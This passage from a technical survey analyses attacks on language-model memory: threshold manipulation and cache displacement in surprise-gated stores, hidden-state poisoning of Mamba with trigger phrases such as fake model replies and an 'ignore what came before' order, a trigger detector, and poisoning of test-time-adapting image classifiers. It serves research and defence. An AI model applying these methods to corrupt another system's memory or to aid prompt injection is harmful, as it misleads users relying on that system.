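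After the corrections, the models reproduced the eight-digit passkey in none of 2,250 paired trials, with or without the store. One reason was that the store almost never kept facts from near the start, where every token scores as surprising. During training, the filter would have picked about 38% of the digits when they were close to the question, but only 7–9% after they were moved earlier in the training texts.

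HOLA's cache could have the opposite bias. It compares scores across the whole text, so large early errors would help early tokens stay in the cache, unless the learned step size made their writes small. Hostile text at the start of a sequence would therefore be more likely to stay in HOLA's cache than in SR-TTT's.

Swamynathan forced SR-TTT to store every passkey digit, but exact recall was still zero in 450 trials for each of two versions. Accuracy on individual digits was at most 17.4%, compared with 10% for guessing. The model multiplied the store's output by only about 0.08 before using it, so an attacker who planted false content there would probably change few answers. The selection rule is still worth analysing, because a model that made better use of its store could have the same weakness.

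### Raising a moving threshold

An attacker can keep a fact out of an SR-TTT store by raising the threshold just before the fact arrives. Suppose the model reads 64 tokens at a time, and each window moves the threshold a tenth of the way towards that window's own 95th percentile. In ordinary text the threshold is 1, the victim's fact has a loss of 2, and the hostile text has a 95th percentile of 4. After n hostile windows, the threshold is

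4 − 3 × 0.9ⁿ.

The threshold passes 2 after four windows and reaches 2.95 after ten. When ordinary text resumes, it takes seven windows to fall below 2 again, so the model rejects the fact if it appears in any of the first six. In this example, 640 hostile tokens block storage of the fact for about 380 tokens afterward. The calculation assumes a smoothing rate and ignores the condition on the whole chunk.

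Only the top 5% of a window's losses affect its 95th percentile, so about four high-loss tokens in every 64 are enough to raise it, and the rest of the passage can be ordinary prose. The high-loss tokens also enter the store while they remain above the threshold, and may push out earlier entries.

The reverse attack uses a run of predictable sentences to lower the threshold, so that a false statement with only moderate loss can enter the store. A monitor that looks for unusually surprising text would miss this attack.

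A moving percentile threshold limits steady floods of hostile text. If the text keeps the same distribution of losses, the threshold rises until only about 5% of its tokens pass, so the timing of an attack matters more than its volume.

### Fixed thresholds and novelty rules

With a fixed threshold, hostile text can't make it harder for later facts to enter, but any number of hostile tokens can pass. In *Write What Matters* (2026), a gate computes a write probability from each token's vector and leaves the memory unchanged if the probability is below 0.5. The probability doesn't measure surprise, so at least in the first layer, an attacker can look for words that pass without knowing what the memory holds. Training penalises frequent writing, but the penalty doesn't cap the number of writes once the model is in use.

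*AURA* also sets a target write rate during training, but its robot policy learns to write when an observation would change the next action. On a synthetic recall task, writing this way succeeded every time, while random or periodic writing at the same rate succeeded about 37% of the time. A gate trained on token prediction loss stopped writing. Tying the score to actions could make irrelevant surprises less useful to an attacker, but an attacker who wants to change the robot's next action would already be looking for inputs that score high.

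A store can also resist repetition by comparing keys. *Remembering Distinct Items, Not Tokens* (Pal and Rojkova, 2026) proposes a cache that opens a new slot only if a token's key differs enough from every stored key, and otherwise merges the token into the nearest slot. Repeating one hostile sentence therefore takes up only one slot. In a test with 64 facts repeated four times each, the cache matched full attention's perfect recall with 64 entries instead of 256. A stream of new keys makes the basic version grow without limit, which uses up the operator's memory but doesn't remove the victim's facts. Because the cache compares only keys, it doesn't treat a changed value under an old key as new.

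Pal and Rojkova's second version has a limit, which rises while many new items arrive and falls when fewer do. When the store is over the limit, it drops the least-used entry, and usage counts decay over time. An attacker could exploit this by first writing many new keys, which are stored because they are novel, and then repeating each one to keep its usage count high. Suppose the limit rises from 64 to 128 during the burst. When it falls back to 64, the store drops half of its entries, and a fact that appeared once, long ago, is likely to be among them.

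*Back from the Future* (2026) selects entries from an ordinary KV cache by how well later text predicts earlier tokens. At each refresh it recomputes the scores and keeps the least predictable tokens, so hostile tokens with high scores can be dropped later, unlike in HOLA. But an attacker might get a true fact dropped by repeating it, because the repetition makes the first mention predictable. For example, if a hostile passage repeats an account number while calling it out of date, the cache could keep the hostile version and discard the original.

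| Rule | Example | Attack it invites | How long later facts stay locked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold on a learned score | *Write What Matters* | Fill the slots with tokens that all pass | No lockout from the threshold |
| Fixed novelty threshold, unlimited slots | First cache of Pal and Rojkova | Use up the operator's memory with new keys | No lockout |
| Moving percentile | SR-TTT | Raise the threshold just before a fact | Until the threshold falls again |
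| Top list with fixed scores | HOLA | Outscore everything in the cache | Rest of the sequence |
| Top list with recomputed scores | *Back from the Future* | Make a fact predictable from later text | Until the scores change at a refresh |

### Measured attacks on score-based selection

Nobody appears to have attacked HOLA or SR-TTT. The closest experiments are on models that answer questions about images. These models turn an image into many tokens, and some save computation by scoring the tokens and discarding the lowest. The scores usually come from attention, not surprise, but the attacker has the same aim of making useless tokens score higher than useful ones.

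Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is More — Until It Breaks*, altered only the parts of an image that the model had ranked lowest. Their attack raised the scores of these parts above those of the most important ones, so the model discarded the most important ones. The share of normal accuracy that a model kept on attacked images differed by an average of 47.61 percentage points between runs with and without token selection, compared with 2.36 for the baseline attacks. A version of the attack also worked without access to the target model.

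In a separate test with random noise, Zhang and colleagues made the model keep the tokens it would have kept for the clean image. Accuracy recovered almost to its normal level, so the noise did most of its harm by changing the token ranking. The same control would suit HOLA, where an experimenter could run the model on hostile text while forcing its caches to keep the tokens they would have kept without that text.

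In *Still There, No Longer Seen*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assumed a weaker attacker, who could see the part of the model that encodes images but not the language model, the question or the selection method. On average, the model answered correctly from the full set of tokens but incorrectly after selection for 20.35% of the attacked images. The attack made the full model fail on only 6.92%. Smaller stores were easier to attack. In one test, the rate of selection-only failures rose from 7.6% when the model kept 192 tokens to 27.0% when it kept 32. A defence that made the ranking more stable greatly reduced these failures, but an attack designed around the defence brought some of them back.

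Token selection can also help the defender. *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs* (2026) reports a selection rule that had the highest accuracy in its comparison on both attacked and clean images, even when the attack accounted for token selection. Working on text models, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *When Efficiency Meets Safety* that crafted text can draw attention away from the rest of a prompt, which the cache then drops. These results make cache displacement more plausible, but they don't show that it works in HOLA, because pixels are easier to optimise than words and HOLA uses write size rather than attention scores.

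Even without an attacker, selection can remove important text. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025) finds that standard methods drop some instructions more than others, so the model ignores the dropped instructions and may reveal its system prompt. *Taming the Fragility of KV Cache Eviction in LLM Inference* attributes part of the risk to the assumption that the same entries stay important throughout. HOLA makes a similar assumption because it fixes each token's score when the token arrives, before any question shows which tokens matter.

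One remedy would be to make the scores decay. *KV-Cache Eviction as an Online Caching Problem* (Avdimetaj, 2026) proves that a rule that keeps the tokens with the most accumulated attention can do arbitrarily worse than the best possible choice if it has no decay or preference for recent tokens. In the proof, decoy tokens gather attention early and then hold their places forever, while the model needs a token that the rule has dropped. The paper contains no experiments, and HOLA's scores don't accumulate, but hostile tokens could hold their places in the same way. If HOLA's scores shrank by 0.1% per token, a hostile score would halve in 693 tokens. Scores for true facts would shrink just as fast, which would undo some of the advantage over a recency cache.

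An operator could instead limit how many places each source can fill, for example by allowing a fetched web page 16 of the 64. The page could then displace at most 16 entries, however high its scores. The model would have to track where each token came from, and it would discard useful text from a page with more than 16 important tokens.

Deleting hostile entries may not be enough. In *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV Cache*, the strongest attacks produced the attacker's chosen answer up to about 90% of the time after the model had lost access to the hostile image. Some worked even when the model had seen the image only during the first turn. The image's influence survived in the keys and values of later, harmless tokens. HOLA's higher layers also compute their keys and values from vectors influenced by earlier text, so its caches could keep traces of a passage after all the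 passage's tokens have been removed.

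## Measured attacks that erase the state of recurrent language models

Hidden state poisoning is the closest thing to a measured attack on memories that write more when an input is surprising. In January 2026, Le Mercier and colleagues reported that short phrases could make Mamba lose information it had just read. They later revised the results. But Mamba doesn't have this kind of memory, so the work is useful for understanding how inputs control forgetting, and much less useful for understanding the role of surprise.

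### How a short phrase can overwrite the state

Mamba stores what it has read in a state, which it updates at every token. In the simplified form that Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, give, each number h in the state changes as

h ← exp(Δa)h + Δbx

Here x is the token's input, b is a weight computed from the token, and a is a negative number fixed in training. The gate Δ, also computed from the token, controls both forgetting and writing. If a = −1, a token with Δ = 0.01 keeps 99% of the old state and gives its own input a weight of 0.01b. A token with Δ = 2 keeps 14% and gives its input a weight of 2b. *Mamba* (2023), which introduced the design, describes resetting the state with a large Δ as useful, for example at the boundary between two documents.

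Δ is a learned function of the token, not a gradient, and it doesn't depend on how well the state predicts the input. But it resembles the forgetting gate of Gated DeltaNet, which uses the same kind of formula to compute the fraction of the state it keeps.

Le Mercier and colleagues prove that a short sequence can make new input outweigh the old state. Suppose each hostile token shrinks the state to at most a fraction ρ of its size. After L tokens, the old content has at most ρᴸ times its original size ‖h‖. If the last token adds an input of size m, the old content is smaller than that input once

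L > ln(‖h‖/m) / (−ln ρ).

With ρ = 0.5 and an old state ten times as large as the new input, four tokens are enough.

The proof has two limitations. Every token in Mamba shrinks the state a little, so ordinary text also satisfies the condition if it is long enough. An attacker therefore needs tokens that shrink it quickly. Old content that is smaller than the new input may also still be readable if the two point in different directions.

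### The benchmark and Mamba's scores

To measure the effect on answers, Le Mercier and colleagues built RoBench-25 from 120 abstracts of machine learning papers, each with two true-or-false questions. In the main test, the model reads one abstract, then a hostile phrase (the trigger), then six other abstracts, and then answers the questions about the first. The prompt is about 1,800 tokens long. The seven main triggers were written in plain language and required no access to the model.

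They report a skill score, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect result:

skill = max(0, (accuracy − 0.5)/0.5)

Mamba-2.8B was weak even without an attack, answering 149 of 240 questions correctly, a skill of 0.24. The triggers lowered its skill by 62% on average when the prompt had no defensive instructions. Across all four versions of the prompt, with and without a warning at the start and a reminder before the question, the average fall was about 46%.

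Accuracy shows the size of the effect more clearly. Across 960 answers per condition, Mamba scored 61.5% without a trigger. Five of the seven triggers lowered this by a statistically significant 5.0 to 8.1 percentage points, and the other two lowered it by about 2 points.

Pythia-2.8B, a transformer of the same size trained on the same data, was meant to show whether the weakness was specific to Mamba. But its clean skill was only 0.03, so an attack could hardly lower it, and its 58% improvement under attack amounts to two or three more correct answers out of 240. SmolLM3-3B is a more useful comparison because it can do the task, and the triggers had almost no effect on it. However, unlike Mamba-2.8B, it has been trained to follow instructions, so the recurrent state may not be the only reason for the difference.

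An earlier version of the paper put Mamba's average fall at 71%, but that figure was affected by a scoring error. For one trigger, the scoring code cut off the first character of every answer, so "True" became "rue" and counted as wrong. Mamba's accuracy under this trigger was 59.7%, not zero. The skill score hid the error because it gives 0 both to a model that guesses and to one that gets every answer wrong.

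### Erased memory or a confused model

The five triggers that did significant harm all contained a fake reply attributed to the model. The two that did little were a plain order to ignore what came before and a fake system alert. If Mamba had simply been following instructions to forget, the plain order should have worked better.

In a larger search with similar results, Le Mercier and colleagues had another language model propose new triggers and learn from their scores. Among the 108 triggers that the scoring error didn't affect, the most harmful was a fabricated reply about deleted content, which lowered accuracy from 59.2% to 51.7%. A version about keeping the content instead still lowered accuracy by 5.4 points, while two unrelated sentences, one about a lighthouse and one about an orchestra, lowered it by 1.3 and 0.4 points. With 240 answers per trigger, each accuracy has a standard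 error of about 3 points, and the most harmful of 108 triggers will tend to look more harmful than it is. Even so, the presence of a fabricated reply seems to matter more than what the reply says.

This leaves two explanations. The phrase may overwrite the state, as the proof suggests, or the information may survive while the fake reply makes the model misidentify the type of text and the kind of answer required.

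Some information probably survives the attack. For the six triggers without the scoring problem, Mamba's average skill under attack was 0.08 on the bare prompt and 0.15 when a reminder to recall the first abstract came before the question. A reminder can't restore erased content, although this one named the abstract's title, which might have helped in other ways. A better test would try to read the fact directly from the state before and after the trigger. Yarden and colleagues did this for harmless text by training simple classifiers on the states of Mamba-2 models.

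### Why overwriting the first block was not enough

Mamba-2.8B has 64 blocks, each with its own state. Le Mercier and colleagues searched for six-token phrases that would overwrite the first block's state. They compared the state after an abstract followed by the phrase with the state after the phrase alone. At each position in the phrase, they tried 1,000 random tokens and kept the one that made the two states most similar. The best phrase reached a cosine similarity of 0.997, so the direction of the first block's state depended almost entirely on those six tokens.

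A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and mutates the best phrases, raised the similarity above 0.998, but most of its phrases harmed the answers less than the handwritten triggers did. The attack had optimised the effect on one block, which was a poor guide to the effect on the whole model. An attacker who maximised the size of a write instead of its effect on an answer would face the same difficulty.

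Experiments by Yarden and colleagues help explain the result. They gave an 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model a name, then a phone book, and asked for that person's number. Increasing Δ on just the ten or so tokens of the right number made accuracy almost perfect, and reducing it brought accuracy close to zero, so the gates alone can determine whether the model retains a fact. But when they corrected the gates one layer after another, the gains were small and built up over many early and middle layers, which suggests that clearing one block should do only limited damage.

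An attacker can't set these gates directly, or change the gates that stored a fact by adding a passage after it. An earlier passage might affect them, because deeper layers compute their gates from vectors that already contain context. In the same study, marking the right entry with a short label more than doubled accuracy on long phone books. A similar label on a hostile page might cause a false entry to be stored more strongly, though nobody appears to have tried this.

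Le Mercier and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on the middle of the network. They measured the length of each block's output just after the trigger and compared it with the skill score. For block 29 they report a correlation of −0.97, which would mean that larger outputs almost perfectly predict lower scores.

That figure still includes the mistaken zero, and with the corrected score the correlation is only about −0.10. Leaving that trigger out gives −0.94, but this is based on seven points, and the block was chosen from 64 because its correlation was the strongest. The excluded trigger produced the largest output at block 29 but lowered Mamba's accuracy by less than 2 points, so an alarm based on output length would react most strongly to one of the least harmful phrases.

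### Mamba-2 and models with attention

The table gives skill scores for the seven plain-language triggers. Jamba and Nemotron are hybrids with some attention layers. The prompts for Mamba-2 and Nemotron included the reminder.

| Model | No trigger | Average with trigger | Worst trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8B | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Pythia-2.8B (transformer) | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Mamba-2-2.7B | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
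| Jamba-1.7-Mini | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.68 |

Results on Mamba-2 are more relevant to delta-rule models because Mamba-2, like Gated DeltaNet, has one forgetting rate per head. An attacker has to trigger many heads at once to clear the whole state. The seven triggers had mixed effects on Mamba-2, and some raised its score.

The automated search then tested 95 phrases on Mamba-2, and 37 reduced its skill to zero. The clean model had only 134 of 240 answers right, so falling to chance lowered its accuracy by only about 6 points. The content of a phrase again mattered less than its form. A remark about the weather scored 0.08 when labelled as the model's answer and 0.17 when labelled as a message from the user.

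Jamba-1.7-Mini has 52 billion parameters and one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers, and the plain triggers had no effect on it. Nemotron-3-Nano, with 23 Mamba-2 layers and 6 attention layers, lost about 10 points of accuracy under one trigger and none under the other six. Attention probably recovers what the recurrent layers lose. But these models are also much stronger, which may explain their resistance, and nobody has tested them with the attention layers disabled.

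Jamba became more likely to follow injected instructions when a combination of trigger-like phrases came before them. On a standard prompt injection benchmark, it carried out the attacker's task 49.0% of the time with the instruction alone and 74.3% with the phrases added. The same combination raised the rate from 40.3% to 51.0% in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and lowered it from 27.2% to 16.5% in a 70-billion-parameter one.

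Le Mercier and colleagues take this as a sign that damage to the hidden state makes prompt injection easier. If that were the main cause, I would expect a clearer difference between the architectures. A fabricated reply alone raised the rate by a factor of 1.46 for both Jamba and the larger Llama, although Llama has no recurrent state.

One trigger from the genetic search, which contained a special end-of-document token, seemed far more powerful. It reduced Mamba, Jamba and Pythia to zero skill, but the instruction-trained transformers resisted it. Since Pythia is a transformer, the effect can't depend on a recurrent state alone.

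The scoring error may explain this result too. The faulty code removed special tokens when it converted the output back to text, which shortened the prompt. It then cut off as many characters as the original prompt had contained, which would delete the start of the answer. The revised paper attributes Mamba's score of zero with this token alone to the error. The other models' collapse needs retesting before anyone relies on it.

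### A second report of memory collapse

Bonetto used gradients to search for text that makes Mamba forget as fast as possible. In a 130-million-parameter Mamba, this text reduced the fraction of the slowest-fading part of the state kept at each token from 0.98 to 0.32, and reduced accuracy from 72.3% to 19.8%.

These numbers are hard to accept as they stand. The paper reports losses of 42 to 53 points on several kinds of task, including school mathematics. Losing that much would require a clean score of at least 42%, but models this small normally solve almost no school mathematics problems. In a later experiment, where the attacker tried to avoid detection, the hostile text had slightly higher retention than harmless text (0.910 compared with 0.894). In a 2.8-billion-parameter model, shuffled text used as the attack differed from normal text by only 0.0009. The search method is worth trying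 on other models, but the reported collapse is weak evidence that it works.

### Detecting triggers with CLASP

*CLASP* (Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder, 2026) describes a detector that screens documents before another model reads them. The detector runs each document through Mamba-2.8B and records the outputs of 26 blocks at every token. It summarises these outputs as up to 409 numbers, which a set of decision trees uses to classify each token as hostile or harmless. It classifies a document as hostile if any token scores above a threshold.

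The detector was tested on 2,483 résumés, each in three versions: unchanged, with one or two hostile phrases, and with harmless phrases of similar form in the same places. The F1 score, which combines the share of hostile documents found with the share of alarms that are correct, was 99.3% when the résumés were new but the triggers had appeared in training. It averaged 96.9% when one trigger was left out of training.

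For a harder test, they divided the 15 triggers into three structurally different groups, trained on two at a time and tested on the third. The F1 score averaged 91.6%. It was lowest, at 82.2%, for the group with special tokens and language about deletion or safety. They chose the threshold using the test documents, which an operator facing an unknown attack couldn't do.

False alarms would also be a bigger problem in practice, because hostile documents would be rarer than in the test set, where they made up a third. If one résumé in 1,000 were hostile, the detector would raise about four false alarms for each correct one at the error rates measured for familiar triggers, and more than 100 at the rates for the hardest group. Real résumés might produce fewer false alarms, since half of the harmless test documents contained phrases made to resemble attacks.

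A deeper problem is that some labels don't match the phrases' measured effects. The detector learned to treat the phrase about keeping content as harmless, but the revised attack paper found that this phrase lowered Mamba's score by 5.4 points. One of the phrases labeled hostile is the trigger whose apparent effect came from the scoring error. The detector may therefore have learned to distinguish language about forgetting from language about remembering, and a damaging attack with different wording could get past it.

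Le Mercier and colleagues used only résumés and didn't test attackers who know about the detector. The detector could also be too slow for long contexts. At 1,032 tokens per second, it processes a résumé in just over a second, but a million-token context would take about 16 minutes on the same hardware.

### No published test on delta-rule models

Nobody appears to have run these attacks on Gated DeltaNet or Kimi models. The geometric part of the proof still applies to both designs because they use learned forgetting rates that depend on the token, as Cerruti and colleagues describe. In Gated DeltaNet, error correction never makes old content larger if keys have length 1 and θ is between 0 and 1, so a run of tokens with a high α shrinks the old content at least as fast as the proof requires.

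Mamba's Δ links forgetting to writing, but Gated DeltaNet computes forgetting (α) and writing (θ) separately, so a token could erase the memory and write almost nothing. After erasure, text that the memory used to predict well would produce large errors again, and the model would write it as if it were new. Either harmless text or the attacker's next sentences could refill the memory this way.

*Integral DeltaNet* points out that a recurrent state can't recover information it has lost. Attention layers might recover it, and Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear have a larger share of these layers than Jamba, so plain triggers would probably have little effect on the two models' answers to prompts as short as those in RoBench-25. A fair test would run the benchmark on one of the two, with harmless phrases of the same length as a control, and then repeat it on a version without attention. It would also record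 α and the size of each write, to show whether any lost answers come from forgetting, large prediction errors or neither.

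## Poisoning image classifiers that adapt during use

Researchers have measured poisoning through unlabelled input most thoroughly in image classifiers. A classifier trained on clear photographs often fails on foggy or blurred ones. Test-time adaptation addresses this by updating the trained classifier on the unlabelled images it receives. In *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023), a classifier got 19.2% of low-contrast images right before adapting and 84.3% after adapting to 40 batches of 200 such images. But in a shared service, everyone's images update the same model, so one user's images can change the answers another user gets.

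### How one image changes the statistics for another

Many image classifiers use batch normalisation, which rescales each internal feature z as

γ(z − μ)/σ + β.

In ordinary use, all four numbers are fixed after training. The mean μ and standard deviation σ come from the training images, and the model learns γ and β. The simplest form of adaptation replaces μ and σ with the mean and standard deviation of the current batch. This cancels shifts that affect every image in the batch, such as the greyness of fog.

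Suppose one feature has the values 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3 in a batch of five images, and the last value belongs to the victim's image. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.89, so normalization changes the victim's value from 3 to 1.12 (ignoring γ and β). If an attacker replaces the middle image with one whose value is 12, the mean rises to 4 and the standard deviation to 4.10. The victim's normalized value is now −0.24, although the victim's image hasn't changed. Many networks set negative values to zero in the next step, which would remove the feature from the victim's image.

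Each image has less influence in a larger batch. In a batch of 200, ten malicious images whose values lie 10 standard deviations above the benign mean raise the mean by half a standard deviation and multiply the standard deviation by about 2.4. A benign value that would have been normalized to 1 then becomes about 0.2. The classifier normalizes many features in many layers, so modest shifts can add up to a wrong answer.

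The next batch gets new statistics, so the effect normally lasts for only one batch. Some methods keep a running average instead. One of them, dynamic unsupervised adaptation (DUA), processes one image at a time. With the settings Cong and colleagues used, the first image gets a weight of 9.9%, and later weights shrink towards 0.5%. After ten images, about 55% of the stored statistics come from those ten, so an attacker who submits images early has a lot of influence.

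### How one image changes the weights for another

The other common form of adaptation takes gradient steps that make predictions more confident. TENT, the best-known method, uses batch statistics and also updates γ and β to reduce the entropy of the predictions. Entropy measures uncertainty and is zero when the model gives one class all the probability.

Consider a classifier with two classes, A and B, which computes a score s and gives class A the probability p = σ(s), where σ is now the sigmoid function. A positive score means A. The derivative of the entropy with respect to the score is −s·p(1 − p). If every score includes a shared offset β, a gradient step with step size θ therefore changes β by

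θ·s·p(1 − p).

Suppose the victim's image has a score of −0.1, so the classifier correctly chooses B. The attacker submits an image with a score of 1.5. With θ = 0.5, one step raises β by 0.11, which moves the victim's score to 0.01, and the classifier now chooses A. In a real batch, averaging over all the images weakens each one's effect, so the attacker would need more images or more steps. But the change in β lasts until other images reverse it. TENT normally predicts with the old γ and β while it computes the new ones, so a malicious image affects the current batch through the statistics and later batches through γ and β.

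An image doesn't change β in this example if the model gives both classes equal probability (p = 0.5). The change is largest when the model is about 82% confident, and at 99.9% confidence it is about 3% of that maximum.

Cong and colleagues also studied a classifier that adapts by predicting rotations. The model rotates each image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and learns to identify the rotation. The correct answer is known without a label, so the loss measures prediction error. This method, called test-time training, updates the classifier's main feature extractor instead of a separate memory.

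### The attacks of 2023

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) introduced the Distribution Invading Attack in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*. The attacker computes the batch statistics with the malicious images included, runs the victim's image through the classifier, and measures how far the output is from the attacker's target label. The attacker then uses gradients to change the pixels of the malicious images so that the output moves closer to that label, and repeats these steps many times without altering the victim's image.

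This attacker knows a lot, including the model's current weights and the other images in the batch, but doesn't need the training data or the name of the adaptation method. Wu and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, which contain small corrupted pictures in 10 and 100 classes respectively, and on ImageNet-C, which contains larger photographs. The table shows how often the victim's image received the attacker's label in batches of 200.

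| Dataset | Malicious images | Success, batch statistics only | Success, TENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 10 | 25.9% | 23.2% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 40 | 92.8% | 83.9% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 20 | 93.7% | 72.8% |
| ImageNet-C | 5 | 80.8% | 75.7% |
| ImageNet-C | 10 | 99.5% | 98.7% |

The attack was designed to exploit only the shared statistics, and TENT's gradient steps slightly weakened it. These numbers are therefore strong evidence that shared statistics are dangerous, but weak evidence about poisoning through learning. The attack also seemed to work better against networks with more normalisation layers. With 40 malicious images on CIFAR-10-C, it succeeded 92.8% of the time against a network with 28 such layers and 79.1% against one with 16, though the two networks differ in other ways.

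An attacker can also try to raise the error rate on benign images in general. With 20 malicious images per batch, the error rate on the benign ImageNet-C images rose from 47.8% to 79.0%. These tests did not limit how the malicious images could look, but in a separate test, an attack using 32 images with almost invisible changes still succeeded nearly 100% of the time on ImageNet-C.

Cong and colleagues assumed a much weaker attacker, who can't see the target's weights, its outputs or other users' images. The attacker knows the adaptation method and has images similar to the training data. They train a substitute model on these images, then optimise the poisoned images on that model and hope that the effect carries over to the target. Against TENT, the poisoned images make the substitute as uncertain as possible. Against rotation prediction, they make it predict every rotation incorrectly.

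In the best-known result, ten poisoned images cut DUA's accuracy from 76.20% to 41.83%. The poison was ordinary random noise, so the attack needed no substitute model. The result fits the calculation that ten early images supply more than half of DUA's statistics. TENT was much harder to damage. After 40 batches containing only poisoned images (8,000 in all), its accuracy had fallen by 12.5 points on foggy pictures and 15.2 points on low-contrast ones. When a fifth of the input was poisoned, the losses were 4.9 and 11.6 points.

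Rotation prediction was the easiest method to poison through learning. Fifty poisoned images cut accuracy on blurred pictures from about 62% to 30.9%. Cong and colleagues attribute this to the method changing more weights than TENT and DUA, which adjust only the normalisation layers. The loss function may also have contributed, because a wrong answer about a known rotation produces a large gradient. The poisoned images had losses of around 1.5, compared with close to zero for clean images.

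### A test with more realistic limits

Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that the earlier studies overstated the danger. A customer of an online service can't normally read its current weights or see what other customers upload. An attacker also can't expect to submit all the poison before anyone else uses the model. This last objection applies to Cong and colleagues' main experiments, but they also tested poisoned images mixed with clean ones.

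Su and colleagues gave their attacker the model's original weights, which are often public, and its outputs for the attacker's own images. They placed poisoned batches between benign ones. This largely prevents attacks through batch statistics, so an attack has to work through what the model has learned.

They adapted the 2023 attacks to these rules and added two new ones. In both new attacks, the attacker keeps a copy of the model and updates it to match the answers the service returns. The attacker also keeps the internal features of the poisoned images close to those of normal images, so that what the model learns from the poison carries over to other people's images. One attack uses images that leave the model uncertain and make it assign as little probability as possible to the right class. The other uses images that make the model confident in a wrong class.

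The table shows error rates on benign CIFAR-10-C images when half of all images were poisoned. Without adaptation, the classifier's error rate was 43.8%.

| Adaptation method | No attack | Stronger of the two 2023 attacks | Uncertain images | Confident, wrong images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.7% | 33.8% | 73.9% | 54.1% |
| EATA | 18.0% | 23.4% | 29.7% | 45.2% |
| SAR | 18.9% | 19.5% | 24.6% | 26.8% |
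| CoTTA | 16.5% | 17.7% | 17.5% | 18.1% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 18.8% | 17.0% | 19.1% |

EATA and SAR filter out images that seem unreliable. CoTTA averages its weights over time, and ROID keeps mixing its original weights back in. Under attack, CoTTA and ROID lost less than three points and remained far better than a classifier that didn't adapt, while TENT became much worse than that classifier.

The results support the claim that adaptation can be much more robust than the 2023 studies suggested, but only for some methods. The old attacks were also at a disadvantage, because the Distribution Invading Attack relies on poisoned images being in the same batch as the victim's. The better methods lost more accuracy on ImageNet-C. When the poison arrived in one burst, a simple older attack raised CoTTA's error rate from 62.5% to 72.4%, which was still lower than the unadapted classifier's 82.0%.

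Some limits on the attacker were loose, since by default it supplied half of the images and could change each pixel by up to 30% of its range. Even with only a tenth of the images poisoned, TENT's error rate rose from 20.7% to 39.2%, while EATA's rose from 18.0% to 22.2% and SAR's by about one point. A simple method that increases the model's confidence can therefore be vulnerable when a fairly small share of the images is poisoned, and filtering makes a large difference at that share.

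### Later attacks on marked images and shared models

*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes a less conspicuous attack. It aims to make the classifier give the attacker's label only to images with a chosen mark, such as a small patch or a faint wave pattern, and treat other images normally. The attacker knows the classifier's original weights but not the adaptation method or anyone else's images. They use their own pictures, some with the mark and some without, to develop malicious images, then submit these alongside other people's images.

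The two aims conflict: the gradients for changing the marked images and for leaving the others alone pointed partly against each other in 99.9% of the optimisation steps. Adding the two objectives together gave a success rate of 37.7%, and giving priority to the marked images raised it to 91.0%. On CIFAR-10-C, the success rate ranged from 79% to 96% across five adaptation methods and two kinds of mark, compared with about 3% without an attack.

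These figures again assume that the attacker supplies half of each batch. The success rate was about 60% when the share varied randomly between 10% and 50%, and about 38% when it was usually close to 10%. The attack also relies on batch statistics, so the malicious and marked images have to arrive in the same batch. It therefore doesn't contradict the robustness to poisoning through learning that Su and colleagues found, but their result doesn't show that mixing different users' images in one batch is safe.

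In federated personalisation, each device adapts its own copy of a model and a server combines the changes, so poison can spread even though the devices share no images. In *FedPoisonTTP*, Iftee, Hasan and colleagues (2025) made five of ten devices malicious and poisoned half of the images on each. With TENT, accuracy on the honest devices fell from 81.2% to 78.0% on CIFAR-10-C and from 68.1% to 55.2% on CIFAR-100-C. When the devices didn't combine their changes, honest accuracy on CIFAR-100-C fell only from 68.6% to 67.2%, so most of the harm there came from combining them.

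CoTTA was robust in one shared service, but in a network where half of the participants were hostile, it lost more accuracy than TENT, falling from 65.9% to 50.7% on CIFAR-100-C. Iftee and colleagues suggest that this is because CoTTA updates more weights.

### Defences and recovery

One defence against poisoned statistics is to blend them with the fixed ones from training. In the five-image example, suppose the training mean is 2 and the training variance is 0.8, as in the clean batch. If the training statistics get 60% of the weight, the blended mean is 2.8 and the standard deviation is 2.68. The victim's value is then 0.07 instead of −0.24, which is positive, as in the clean batch, but much smaller than it was there.

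Wu and colleagues found that on ImageNet-C they could give the training statistics a weight of up to about 60% before accuracy suffered. With 20 malicious images in 200, this setting reduced the attack's success rate to about 20%, but only in a model that had also undergone adversarial training (training on deliberately altered images). Using only the training statistics in the last few layers, where the attack shifted the statistics most, gave further protection. With adversarial training but no blending, an attack using 32 malicious images still succeeded more than 70% of the time.

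Another option is to replace the mean with the median. In the example, the median rises from 2 to 3 when the attacker's value is 12, and would rise no further if that value were 1,000. Against the attack on marked images, using the median lowered the success rate on CIFAR-10-C only to between 72% and 84%. This test was especially hard because a median no longer limits the effect of extreme values once the attacker supplies half of the batch.

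For poisoning through learning, Su and colleagues added defences one at a time to a classifier that reduces entropy.

| Defences in use | Error, uncertain images | Error, confident, wrong images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9% | 54.1% |
| Confidence filter | 35.9% | 46.2% |
| Filter and altered copies | 20.1% | 24.0% |
| Filter, altered copies and averaged weights | 19.8% | 20.2% |

The confidence filter ignores images on which the model is too uncertain. With ten classes, the model learns only from images to which it gives one class a probability of about 98% or more. This removes most poisoned images that leave the model uncertain but does little against those designed to look convincing. In the 2026 attack, the malicious images had lower entropy than benign ones, so a filter that removes high-entropy images would not single them out.

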